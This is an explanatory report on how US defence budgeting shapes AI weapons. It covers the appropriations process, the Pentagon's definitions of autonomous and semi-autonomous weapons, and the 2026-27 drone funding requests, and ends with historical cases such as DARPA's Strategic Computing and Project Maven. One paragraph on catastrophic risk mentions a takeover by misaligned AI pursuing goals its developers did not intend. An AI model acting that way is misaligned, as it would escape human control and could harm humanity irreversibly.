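# How defence spending shapes the development of weapons-capable AI systems

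## How armed forces buy technology and what counts as an autonomous weapon

Armed forces pay for artificial intelligence in two forms. The first is autonomy inside weapons, such as software that steers a drone after jamming has cut its radio link, recognises a vehicle in a camera image, or times the firing of a gun. The second is large general-purpose AI models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, which commercial developers build for many uses and militaries adapt to their own work. How militaries buy AI affects what developers build, and arguments about the dangers are largely about which decisions people hand over to software. Most of the public records, and much of the vocabulary, come from the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

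### How a dollar reaches a contractor

Suppose the US Army wants an attack drone with software that recognises tanks. The proposed funding first appears in the president's annual budget request, which sets out what the administration wants to spend in the fiscal year that begins on 1 October. The request does not provide any money, although news stories often report it as if it did.

Congress then considers the same spending twice. Through the National Defense Authorization Act, it sets policy, creates or continues programmes, and states the amounts it permits for them. The fiscal 2025 act authorised $883.7 billion but did not itself allow the Pentagon to spend any of it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the act, authorisation provides no budget authority, which is the legal power to commit federal funds.

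That power comes from an appropriations act. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on appropriations describes how Congress passes one. House and Senate subcommittees hold hearings on the request and draft the bill, each chamber debates its version, and negotiators settle the differences. Both chambers must then approve an identical text before it goes to the president, which in the Senate may take 60 of 100 votes.

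The amounts requested, authorised and appropriated rarely match. For fiscal 2026, the administration requested $882.6 billion for national defence and the final act authorised $890.6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. By the Senate Appropriations Committee's count, the Pentagon's appropriations act, which covers a narrower set of activities, was about $8.4 billion above the request.

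Congress often misses the October deadline for annual funding. It can then pass a continuing resolution, which lets agencies keep spending at a set rate, such as last year's. That can keep an established programme running, but a new drone that had no money last year has no rate to continue. The Pentagon went through two funding lapses and one continuing resolution before it got its full-year money for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*.

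Congress can also provide money outside the yearly cycle. It passes supplemental appropriations for unforeseen needs such as a war. In 2025 it also gave the Pentagon extra funds through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by simple majority. The Congressional Research Service notes that this was the first time it had done so. The Navy planned to buy destroyers and a submarine with the reconciliation money, but Congress disagreed and put more into the regular budget for them than the Navy had requested. The United States Studies Centre's *Trump, Congress and the battle for the defence budget* describes reconciliation as one of several tactics the administration has used to try to weaken Congress's power over spending. Others are rescissions, which cancel money Congress has already provided, and control over apportionment, the step at which the White House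 releases funds to agencies.

Once the Army has its appropriation, it signs a contract, a commitment that budget officials call an obligation. The payment, called an outlay, comes later, as the contractor does the work. The Congressional Research Service's *A Defense Budget Primer* separates obligations from outlays because a year's appropriation, obligations and outlays can differ widely. A headline about "spending" on military AI may refer to any of the three.

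### Research money and purchase money

Congress appropriates money for drone research and drone procurement in separate accounts with separate rules. The Army therefore cannot simply spend development money on buying finished drones.

Research money stays available for two years under the U.S. Code's *Chapter 207*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on research funding lists the codes the Pentagon uses to sort this money. Codes 6.1 to 6.3 run from basic research to advanced technology development. Code 6.4 pays for prototypes and 6.5 for engineering a full system. Code 6.6 covers management, and 6.7 covers upgrades to systems already in service. The Pentagon added code 6.8, for software pilot programmes, in its fiscal 2021 request. The word "research" is therefore somewhat misleading, since only about 16 per cent of the main research budget went to codes 6.1 to 6.3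 in fiscal 2023. New target-recognition software for an existing missile, for example, could be funded from the research budget long after the missile entered service.

Procurement money buys finished equipment. The Pentagon usually has three years to commit it, or five for ships. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on procurement explains that, under the full-funding policy, Congress generally approves the whole cost of a usable item, such as one missile, in a single year. It adds that a major programme normally moves from research money to procurement money only after Milestone C, the formal approval to start production.

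These rules suit a missile, whose design is settled before production starts, better than they suit software. Developers train a machine-learning system on examples instead of programming it rule by rule. They may need to retrain it whenever the enemy changes its camouflage or vehicles, so there is no final version to fund in full.

### Where prototypes die

Suppliers want their products to become programmes of record, which are military programmes with their own lasting place in the budget. Officials then routinely include the programme in each year's budget request, so the supplier can hire and build in the expectation of continued funding. The Maven Smart System, software that brings together intelligence and helps find targets, got this status in March 2026, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

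Major programmes now expect to take more than 12 years to deliver a first working capability, according to a June 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Can the Pentagon Buy Faster*. In that report, *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), GAO attributes the slow pace partly to a budget process in which programmes must secure long-term money before the military knows what it needs. One of its examples is an augmented-reality headset programme for Army soldiers, which GAO found had yet to deliver.

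The Pentagon has ways to avoid its slow standard purchasing process. "Other transaction" agreements are contracts exempt from most ordinary federal purchasing rules, and the services use them heavily for prototypes. A separate fast track, the middle tier of acquisition, aims to field equipment within five years, but it has not always been fast in practice. Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reports that more than $49 billion is going into 23 of the track's most expensive projects. Of 40 programmes that entered the track between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology, and many of those had not reached the prototype stage. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that this made it harder for them to move to the next phase on time. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Report* describes another GAO review, in which none of seven programmes that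 had been through the track was ready for production or fielding.

Other projects produce a working prototype and still fail, because nobody has budgeted to buy it. Suppose the Army's tank-recognising drone passes its trials in November 2026. Fiscal 2027 has already begun, and the services have largely drawn up their plans for fiscal 2028. Unless Congress adds money the Army didn't request or the Pentagon shifts funds from another programme, the Army cannot buy the drone until October 2027 at the earliest, or later under a continuing resolution. A start-up may run out of cash during that gap, though a large contractor can keep paying its engineers.

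Industry calls this gap the "valley of death", a phrase that Defense Daily's *GAO* traces to long-standing difficulty moving technology from the laboratory into military systems. Some of the losses are intended. According to official guidance in a National Academies volume, advanced technology projects "do not necessarily lead to subsequent development or procurement phases", and a military that bought everything it tested would waste a great deal. But timing can end work on a good prototype as easily as on a bad one.

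### The Pentagon's categories

Whether the Army's drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The policy dates from 2012, but the definitions below come from the revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update that text in June 2026.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement, and engaging means using force against a target.

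An operator-supervised weapon also counts as autonomous. It selects and attacks targets on its own, but its designers have given the operator a way to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot, and steer the weapon over the last stretch to the target (terminal guidance).

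A "specific target group" means a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft. A type of target, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. Without that exclusion, an officer could "select" every tank of a given model in a province, send a drone to hunt for them, and call the drone semi-autonomous.

Writers outside the Pentagon often describe semi-autonomous weapons as having a human "in the loop", operator-supervised ones as having a human "on the loop", and the rest as having a human "out of the loop". These are American categories with conventional labels. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the subject notes that no definition has international agreement, so two governments that both oppose "fully autonomous weapons" may be opposing different things.

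### Four cases

A homing missile that a pilot fires at an enemy aircraft is semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the target, even though the missile follows the aircraft without further help and may lock on only after launch. If the same missile were fired into a patch of sky where nobody had picked out an aircraft, it would be selecting its own target. The classification of missiles that lock on after launch therefore depends partly on how crews fire them. Crews must ensure, as far as possible, that the chosen target is the only one the seeker can find when it switches on.

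A warship's close-in gun tracks incoming missiles by radar and shoots at them in the last seconds before impact. In automatic mode, it selects and engages each missile itself because there is no time for a person to choose the target. This makes it an autonomous weapon, and more specifically an operator-supervised one, because a sailor can halt it. In a mode where a person approves each target, it works as a semi-autonomous weapon, but official reviews treat a system with both modes as autonomous.

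The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is an explosive drone that can circle an area for up to nine hours, searching for radar signals that match a library in its memory, and then dive into the source. Its operators choose the region and the kinds of radar to attack, which are a class of target rather than a specific group. In that mode the Harpy is autonomous, and its manufacturer openly agrees, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

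The Harpy's design is decades old, and CSIS uses it to show that a weapon can be autonomous without machine learning, a term that appears nowhere in the Pentagon's definitions. A weapon can also use advanced AI without counting as autonomous. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with small drones that could use AI to correct their course after losing radio contact and computer vision to pick out targets. This software is far more advanced than the Harpy needs. But according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, operators had selected the target groups on their screens. The classification depends on whether a person or the weapon selects the targets, so the drones count as semi-autonomous.

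That line is not always clear. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes before the launch. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If it then searches for them one by one, it is hard to say whether the commander or the software selected those targets, and the Directive does not settle the question. The classification also depends on how a force uses the weapon. Altius, a drone made by the American defence company Anduril, can by some accounts run a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack, and a drone used that way is semi-autonomous.

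The last case is a program that searches satellite images and intercepted signals and gives an officer a ranked list of buildings to strike. This is targeting software, which finds, ranks or recommends targets but does not itself fire. If the program is part of a weapon and the officer chooses from the list, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the program stands alone in a headquarters, it falls into none of the three categories, because the Directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. The classification is the same whether the officer studies each entry for an hour or approves it in seconds.

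*Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper, argues that this leaves a gap. It would count software that picks targets and assigns drones to hit them as an autonomous weapon, even if the software itself does not fly, because it makes the decision that the Pentagon's definition is about. Where no person approves the choice, that seems right, and it follows from the definition's wording. But the paper would also apply the Directive to any software agent whose actions can lead to destruction. That would include the officer's ranked list and many other systems in which a person still makes the selection.

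### General-purpose models and the scale of harm

A general-purpose model doesn't fit any of the categories by itself either. The same model might summarise maintenance records in one office and rank targets in another. If engineers connected it to a launcher and let it choose targets without approval, it would become part of an autonomous weapon.

A general-purpose model is "weapons-capable" if a military could adapt it to find, choose or attack targets, even though its developer built it for something else. The model need not control a weapon now, but it must be able to do these things once somebody connects it and permits the use. That permission is already openly disputed. Early in 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI,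 Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Warnings about such systems range from a single mistaken strike to the end of humanity. The most severe concern catastrophic or existential risk. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a vast scale, such as a nuclear war that killed a hundred million people but left the survivors able to rebuild. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend, would be an existential disaster if no later generation could reverse it, even if people survived. Evidence that military AI makes a nuclear war more likely is therefore not enough, without further premises, to show that it threatens human survival.

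## How much defence money goes to AI weapons

The Pentagon's budget has no line for AI weapons. News reports in 2026 often used as a substitute the $54.6 billion that the Pentagon requested for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office set up in 2025 to speed up the development and purchase of drones. The request was about 240 times the $225.9 million the group had received the year before. By early December 2026 Congress had approved none of that increase, and most of the requested money would have gone to things other than AI.

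### Reconciling the headline figures

The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, with $1 billion in its regular budget and $53.6 billion through reconciliation, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. Some reports give only the $53.6 billion. About 98 per cent of the request depended on this separate reconciliation bill, which Congress had yet to pass. Budget documents call the regular money "discretionary" and the reconciliation money "mandatory", although Congress had no obligation to provide either.

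Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters in April that officials had taken that gamble because reconciliation would give them more freedom over when to commit the money, and because they thought it suited one-time increases and fast-changing technology. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the group would have up to five years to spend the money, or two if it needed to move faster. That is roughly $11 billion to $27 billion a year, so comparing the whole sum with a single year's $225.9 million exaggerates the growth.

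The $225.9 million also leaves out most of what the Pentagon already planned to spend on drones. DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* reported that the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defence against enemy drones. Aircraft accounted for $9.4 billion of the money for autonomous systems, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*.

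For fiscal 2027, the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists requests of $54.0 billion and $20.6 billion for the same two purposes. The total of $74.6 billion matches the rounded figure in the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). It is about four and a half times the previous year's request, assuming officials defined the categories the same way in both years.

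The $54.0 billion is a different total from the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's $54.6 billion. It covers autonomous and remotely operated vehicles across the whole Pentagon but excludes counter-drone defence, which the group's total includes. Both figures include the same $39.2 billion, so adding them would count that money twice.

The White House's *Budget 2027* requests $1.5 trillion for defence, and the group's $54.6 billion is about 3.6 per cent of that. Some commentary puts the share at 15 per cent. The most likely explanation is that $53.6 billion is 15.3 per cent of the $350 billion the Pentagon wanted from reconciliation, and somebody mistook that for a share of the whole budget.

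### What the $53.6 billion would buy

The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the reconciliation money, which it labels "Drone Dominance", into five parts.

| Purpose | Request | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and other uncrewed vehicles | $16.9 billion | 31% |
| Defence against enemy drones | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Logistics | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Software and controls for drones that work together | $4.5 billion | 8% |
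| Personnel, training and exercises | $4.3 billion | 8% |

The vehicles would operate in the air, on the ground, on the water and underwater. The counter-drone money would pay for fixed defences, mobile units and large numbers of interceptors to protect more than 250 sites. For logistics, the Pentagon wanted to lease sites, buy thousands of container platforms and pay commercial carriers to move drones without military transport. An army fighting with drones would have most of these costs even if a human pilot steered every aircraft.

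The $4.5 billion comes closest to what people usually mean by spending on military AI. It would pay for control software, interfaces between drones from different makers, and "intent-based tasking", in which an operator gives a group of drones an objective and the software determines what each should do.

All $53.6 billion sits in one research line, under the budget code for prototypes, although the money would buy vehicles in bulk and train their crews. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs force structure and resources for the Joint Staff, defended the choice in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. He argued that drones now change within weeks, so the Pentagon would buy successive versions instead of settling on one design. The arrangement would also let the group go from testing a drone to buying it without waiting for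 a separate procurement line, the point at which many prototypes are abandoned. But it means that the group's "research" budget does not measure spending on AI research.

### How much of the request is AI

Only a rough estimate is possible. Counting the collaborative software alone gives $4.5 billion, or 8 per cent of the $53.6 billion. Even that may be slightly too high, because it may include work such as connecting two drones' radios, which takes engineering but no machine learning.

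It also leaves out software inside the drones and counter-drone weapons, such as programs that recognise a vehicle or track an incoming aircraft. The budget documents do not list its cost separately from that of airframes, batteries, radios and explosives. If this software made up a tenth of what the Pentagon paid for drones and counter-drone equipment, AI's share of the $53.6 billion would be about 14 per cent; at a quarter, it would be about 23 per cent. Both fractions are assumptions, and the true fraction could be lower for cheap drones that a pilot flies over a video link.

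AI's share of spending is also a poor measure of how much a weapon relies on AI. Once engineers have written a target-recognition program, copying it onto another 100,000 drones costs almost nothing. The program could account for a tiny part of the total cost and still determine what each drone attacks.

It is even harder to say how much would go to autonomous weapons as Directive 3000.09 defines them. The Pentagon's budget category combines "autonomous and remotely operated" systems, and budget tables do not record how crews will use each drone.

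The Pentagon lists most of its other AI spending separately, under a $58.5 billion heading for AI and command networks. The largest item is $46.0 billion for data centres and computing, which the Pentagon calls its "AI Arsenal". The heading also includes $6.8 billion for putting AI into existing equipment and office work, $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related network called Joint Fires, and $2.2 billion for AI research.

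The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal, but that covers only the line under the Secretary's office. The Pentagon's own table adds $16.5 billion for the agency that runs its computer networks, which brings the total to $46 billion. The whole sum depended on budget reconciliation.

Spending on computing is difficult to classify because the same data centre could train a model to find missile launchers and run a chatbot for payroll clerks. Without data centres, the named AI programmes and estimated spending on drone software total roughly $16 billion to $24 billion, or between 1 and 2 per cent of the Pentagon's request. Including data centres raises the share to between 4 and 5 per cent. Both ranges include some administrative software and perhaps some double counting, and they exclude classified work. At least one item, $2.4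 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", has no public description.

### What Congress had funded by December 2026

The regular budget bills all included the full $1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service: the defence authorisation that the House passed, the Senate Armed Services Committee's version and the House Appropriations Committee's bill. None included the $53.6 billion. The Senate committee wanted to withhold some of the group's money, and some of the Defense Secretary's travel budget, until the Pentagon delivered reports that earlier laws had required.

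Larger and more expensive drones fared better because the Pentagon had requested them in the regular budget. It asked for $2.58 billion for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside fighters, and no committee offered less than $2.4 billion. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* lists $977 million to start buying them. The uncertainty therefore mainly affected the plan for cheap drones in very large numbers, the part of the request least like what the Pentagon normally buys.

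Doubts about the reconciliation money appeared within weeks of the request. Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee that writes the Pentagon's appropriations bill, told Air Force officials in April to put their priorities in the regular budget or a supplemental request. Appropriators also had an institutional reason to object. The Congressional Research Service notes that the armed services committees, not the appropriations committees, write the defence part of a reconciliation bill. The 2025 reconciliation law also lacked the usual tables tying each provision to a budget line, which makes it harder for Congress to check where the money goes.

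In June two leading Republican appropriators in the Senate, Susan Collins and Mitch McConnell, indicated that they did not expect a defence reconciliation bill to pass there. President Trump attacked the critics and called for the $350 billion immediately. Three days after the senators spoke, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that if the bill failed, the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive traditional weapons to pay for low-cost autonomous ones, though he conceded that it would buy fewer and move more slowly (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

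Congress would probably resist that trade, because its own bills supported crewed ships and aircraft that the administration had not requested. The administration requested one Arleigh Burke-class destroyer for fiscal 2027, while the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee both wanted two. The Senate committee and House appropriators each added about $1.5 billion for the E-7A Wedgetail, a radar aircraft that the administration had proposed to stop funding.

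The White House's emergency request in June was another possible source of funding. It asked for $87.6 billion, largely for the war with Iran, including $67.1 billion for defence. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, found no dedicated money for AI software in the request, only $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy" with no further detail. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military and would benefit from dedicated funding. But even if the entire $5.1 billion had gone to drones, it would have covered less than a tenth of the missing $53.6 billion.

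Fiscal 2027 then began without a full-year defence budget. Congress had passed a continuing resolution that froze Pentagon spending levels until 11 December (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). The freeze ruled out almost all of the growth planned for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

On 14 October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems. He called it a one-time investment that would take the Pentagon from hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones to millions. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, describes this as separate from the $53.6 billion in the budget request, but that is probably a misunderstanding. The Pentagon's documents put the whole $53.6 billion in reconciliation, so Hegseth was most likely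 asking again for money that Congress had not provided in the six months since April. Adding the two sums to make $100 billion would be a mistake unless the Pentagon shows that they are different requests.

Two weeks later, Congress still had decisions to make on both the regular defence budget and reconciliation, according to *FY 2027 Defense Funding* (Daniels, 2026). In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a bill that would move nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request, about a fifth of it, into regular funding. The committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists drones and counter-drone technology among its priorities, but munitions and missile defence would clearly gain the most, with $47.2 billion for additional munitions and $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, the planned missile shield over the United States. The bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense*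 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), was still a committee draft in mid-November.

On 8 December, House appropriators introduced another continuing resolution, which would last until 19 March 2027 (Smith, 2026, *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*). *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (House Appropriations Committee, 2026) lists two full-year bills attached to it, one for Congress's own costs and one for military construction and veterans, but not the main defence bill. If the measure passes, the drone programme's funding will stay at roughly its old level for nearly half the fiscal year.

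The Pentagon was still buying drones during this time with money from earlier years. In December 2025 the Army announced a $1 billion effort to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years. That is a large order by American standards, but its cost is about one-fiftieth of what the Pentagon asked for in April.

### Other countries

Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026) calculates that the Pentagon's drone request would rank among the world's ten largest military budgets, ahead of those of Ukraine, South Korea and Israel. But the ranking compares money that the Pentagon could spread over five years with other countries' annual budgets, and it depends on how one counts wartime spending. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), for example, put Ukraine's military spending at about $65 billion in 2024, more than the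 drone request. The request equals roughly 2 per cent of SIPRI's estimate of world military spending that year, which was about $2.7 trillion.

Spending is also a poor guide to how many weapons a country gets. Early in 2025, Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year for about $2.6 billion, or less than $600 each. The US Army's order for 340,000 works out at about $2,900 each. Ukraine could field far more drones than the United States with a much smaller defence budget. Neither price shows how capable the drones' software is.

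European spending is spread across national budgets, which rarely separate AI from the equipment that carries it. The European Union's programme, the European Defence Fund, has only about €1 billion a year for research and development across all types of military technology.

The published budgets of China and Russia do not show what share goes to AI. China announces a defence total each year without a public breakdown by programme, and outside analysts think the total leaves out some military research. Chinese purchasing notices show some of what individual units want to buy, but they are not enough to calculate total AI spending. Russia classifies much of its military spending. A precise percentage for either country is therefore a guess, even when it appears beside an American figure taken from a budget table.

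### Military and commercial money

Commercial AI developers can raise more from investors than the Pentagon requested for its drone programme. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That is about one and a half times the request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, 18 times the portion for collaborative software, and 37 times the $2.2 billion that the Pentagon wanted for AI research.

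Anthropic may take several years to spend the money from its share sale, so the sale isn't directly comparable to a year's spending. But Anthropic is a single company and had already completed the sale, while the Pentagon's $53.6 billion was still a request. Only the $46 billion AI Arsenal would bring the Pentagon near commercial scale, and Congress hadn't funded that either.

Companies that build drones and military software depend more on defence spending than developers of general-purpose models do. Lackey notes that private investors have put large sums into new defence technology firms, although these firms still receive less than 1 per cent of the Pentagon's contract dollars. Most of them need government contracts to earn their investors a return. A delayed defence budget can therefore stop a drone maker from opening a factory, while a general-purpose developer can fund its next system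 with money from investors and commercial customers.

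## Whether military money has steered technology before

The claim that military money shapes AI can mean three things. The money may lead industry to build a technology years earlier than it otherwise would have. It may change the technology's direction, so that engineers build something they would otherwise have left alone. Or it may only pay for adapting existing commercial products to military use.

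These three claims have different consequences for AI weapons. If military money mainly speeds up technology, a budget cut delays the weapons. If it changes which technologies get developed, a cut means some of the weapons never get built. If it only pays for adapting existing technology, the underlying software keeps improving whatever Congress does, and the budget affects only how soon that software is used in a weapon. Writers often use evidence for one of these claims to support another, as with the early history of the microchip.

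### Missiles and microchips

Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented the integrated circuit, or chip, in 1958 and 1959, before any missile used one. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the early chips were slow, replaced only a handful of parts each, and cost many times as much as separate transistors. That made them a poor choice for most customers, but missile and spacecraft designers accepted these drawbacks because they badly needed to save space and power. A demonstration computer that Texas Instruments built for the Air Force in 1961 used 587 chips in place of 8,500 transistors and other parts.

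In 1962 NASA announced that the Apollo guidance computer would use Fairchild's chips, and the Air Force soon chose chips to guide the Minuteman II nuclear missile. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) quotes the researcher Slomovic, who credits those two decisions with moving chips into large-scale production. Apollo needed 200,000 of Fairchild's circuits, according to the Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success*. The museum also reports that Texas Instruments' Minuteman contract covered 13 custom designs, and that by 1965 the missile had overtaken Apollo as the largest single user of chips. FAB's *The Pentagon's Chip*, an online history whose figures are only a rough guide, puts the federal share of American chip purchases at about 100 per cent in 1962, 72 per cent in 1965 and less than half by 1972.

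There is good evidence that military and space spending sped up the development of chips. Large orders gave manufacturers a reason to build production lines and learn to run them cheaply. Prices fell, and makers of calculators and office computers began to buy chips. Nobody knows how many years the orders for the Minuteman missile saved. The evidence that this spending changed the direction of development is weaker, since commercial customers also wanted small parts that used little power. The Army tried to set its own direction by paying RCA to develop "micro-modules", tiny stacks of conventional components, but chips soon made them obsolete.

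### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, began a programme to build intelligent machines. The programme ended in June 1993 without building any. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, puts the total cost at $1,000,417,775.68.

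Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund better chips, computer designs and AI software together and pursue whatever worked. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would pay only for things the armed forces could use, so he built the plan around three applications, one each for the Air Force, the Navy and the Army. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes what became of them.

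The Air Force wanted a Pilot's Associate to advise aircrew on tactics, route changes and faults. Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft each paid half of their own development costs, hoping the work would help them win the contract for the next fighter. In a March 1988 simulation, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve and planned a new mission, but it took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing. Faster computers could fix that, but the engineers also needed software that could recognise certain manoeuvres and predict where each aircraft would end up. They could not make this software work, and the system never reached cockpits.

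The Navy used its battle-management software. Developers installed a test version at Pacific Fleet headquarters in Pearl Harbor and fed it the live data the staff received, so officers could try each version on real work and ask for changes. By 1987 the software had cut some planning tasks from 15 hours to 90 minutes.

The Army's application was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a driverless scout. In 1985 Martin Marietta's vehicle followed about 1,000 metres of road in about 1,000 seconds, and two years later it drove around gullies and bushes on a route it had plotted itself. But DARPA kept scheduling public demonstrations, and the engineers spent their time preparing to pass them. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration road but failed in a car park. The Army had no requirement for a robotic vehicle, and one officer complained that this one was huge, slow and painted white.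 DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

The Navy's success may be due as much to the task as to the customer, since planning software works with data that people have already entered, while a vehicle has to interpret sensor readings of a muddy road. But the Navy also knew what it wanted and got a working product within five years, whereas the Army never asked for the vehicle, which nobody finished.

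The programme had a clearer effect on computer hardware. DARPA bought massively parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors, and gave them to researchers when much of the industry doubted that such machines had a future. Roland and Shiman credit DARPA with helping to change the industry's mind, which makes this a case of military money steering technology. DARPA's two favoured suppliers, Thinking Machines and Intel, came to control about two-thirds of the commercial market. But in 1993 GAO criticised DARPA for neglecting software and rival suppliers, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy the next year. Today's AI also runs on processors working in parallel, but most of those chips descend from graphics processors that companies developed for video games.

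### Driverless vehicles and drone video

DARPA had also paid Carnegie Mellon University for test vehicles, setting aside $1.2 million for the first two. The university didn't have to pass yearly demonstrations, so its researchers could work on software that was accurate but still very slow. They kept building robotic vehicles after the Army's scout project ended, and were well prepared when DARPA announced a driverless race across the Mojave Desert.

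In March 2004, 15 driverless vehicles competed for a $1 million DARPA prize on a course of about 140 miles. Carnegie Mellon's went furthest, at a little over seven miles. In 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's won $2 million. In 2007, six vehicles finished a course through mock city streets with traffic, and Carnegie Mellon won. DARPA paid out only $5.5 million in prizes over the three contests, although it also gave some teams development money, and universities and sponsors contributed too.

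In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles should operate without crews by 2015, but they came nowhere near it. Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams from the military-funded driving contests for the driverless-car project that became Waymo. David Hall, who had entered the desert race, developed a spinning laser scanner that most of the 2007 finishers carried, and his company went on to supply many early driverless-car projects. A fairly small sum of military money probably sped up the development of driverless cars and influenced their design, but for years the main result was a civilian industry.

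Project Maven went the other way, from civilian technology to military use. Image recognition had improved quickly since 2012, when a team at the University of Toronto used a neural network to win a contest for labelling photographs and internet companies then invested heavily in the technology. In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Maven to apply this software to drone video, which was arriving faster than analysts could watch it. Google was among the contractors. Since image recognition already existed, the team mainly needed drone footage in which people had labelled the vehicles and buildings, because photographs on the internet show few trucks from directly above. Military analysts were using the software overseas by the end of the year.

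Project Maven adapted technology that companies had already developed, and it moved quickly because they had done the expensive work. But the Pentagon chose what to adapt, and the project later grew into the Maven Smart System, which has no close civilian equivalent.

### Two attempts to measure cause

Case histories cannot show what would have happened without military funding. Comparing budgets does not help much either. Governments and private investors both fund research in promising industries, so public and private spending can rise together even if neither causes the other.

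Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, avoided this problem by using changes in defence research budgets that had little to do with any industry's prospects. Suppose a war scare leads a country to raise its defence research budget by a fifth. If aerospace normally gets a large part of that budget and food processing gets almost none, aerospace will probably get a big increase, even though its prospects have not improved. If private research then rises more in aerospace than in food processing, the public money probably caused the difference. The researchers made this comparison using data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual firms in France.

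They found that a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research led to a rise of roughly 5 per cent in privately funded research. Economists call this crowding in. The opposite, crowding out, happens when public projects take scarce engineers away from private ones. VoxEU's *How government spending defence research benefits private sector*, a column on the same work, gives three possible reasons for crowding in. The government may pay for a costly facility that makes a company's other projects worthwhile, firms may learn from each other's government work, or a firm may have had good projects that no lender would finance.

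A military build-up usually brings equipment orders too, so some of the extra private research may be a response to expected sales. The study also measures only how much research companies do. It is therefore good evidence that defence money increases research, but it can't show whether that money changes what companies work on.

A second study, *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to that question. It compared two kinds of competition in the US Air Force's research programme for small businesses. "Conventional" competitions asked for something specific, such as a coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. "Open" competitions, which began in 2018, let firms propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

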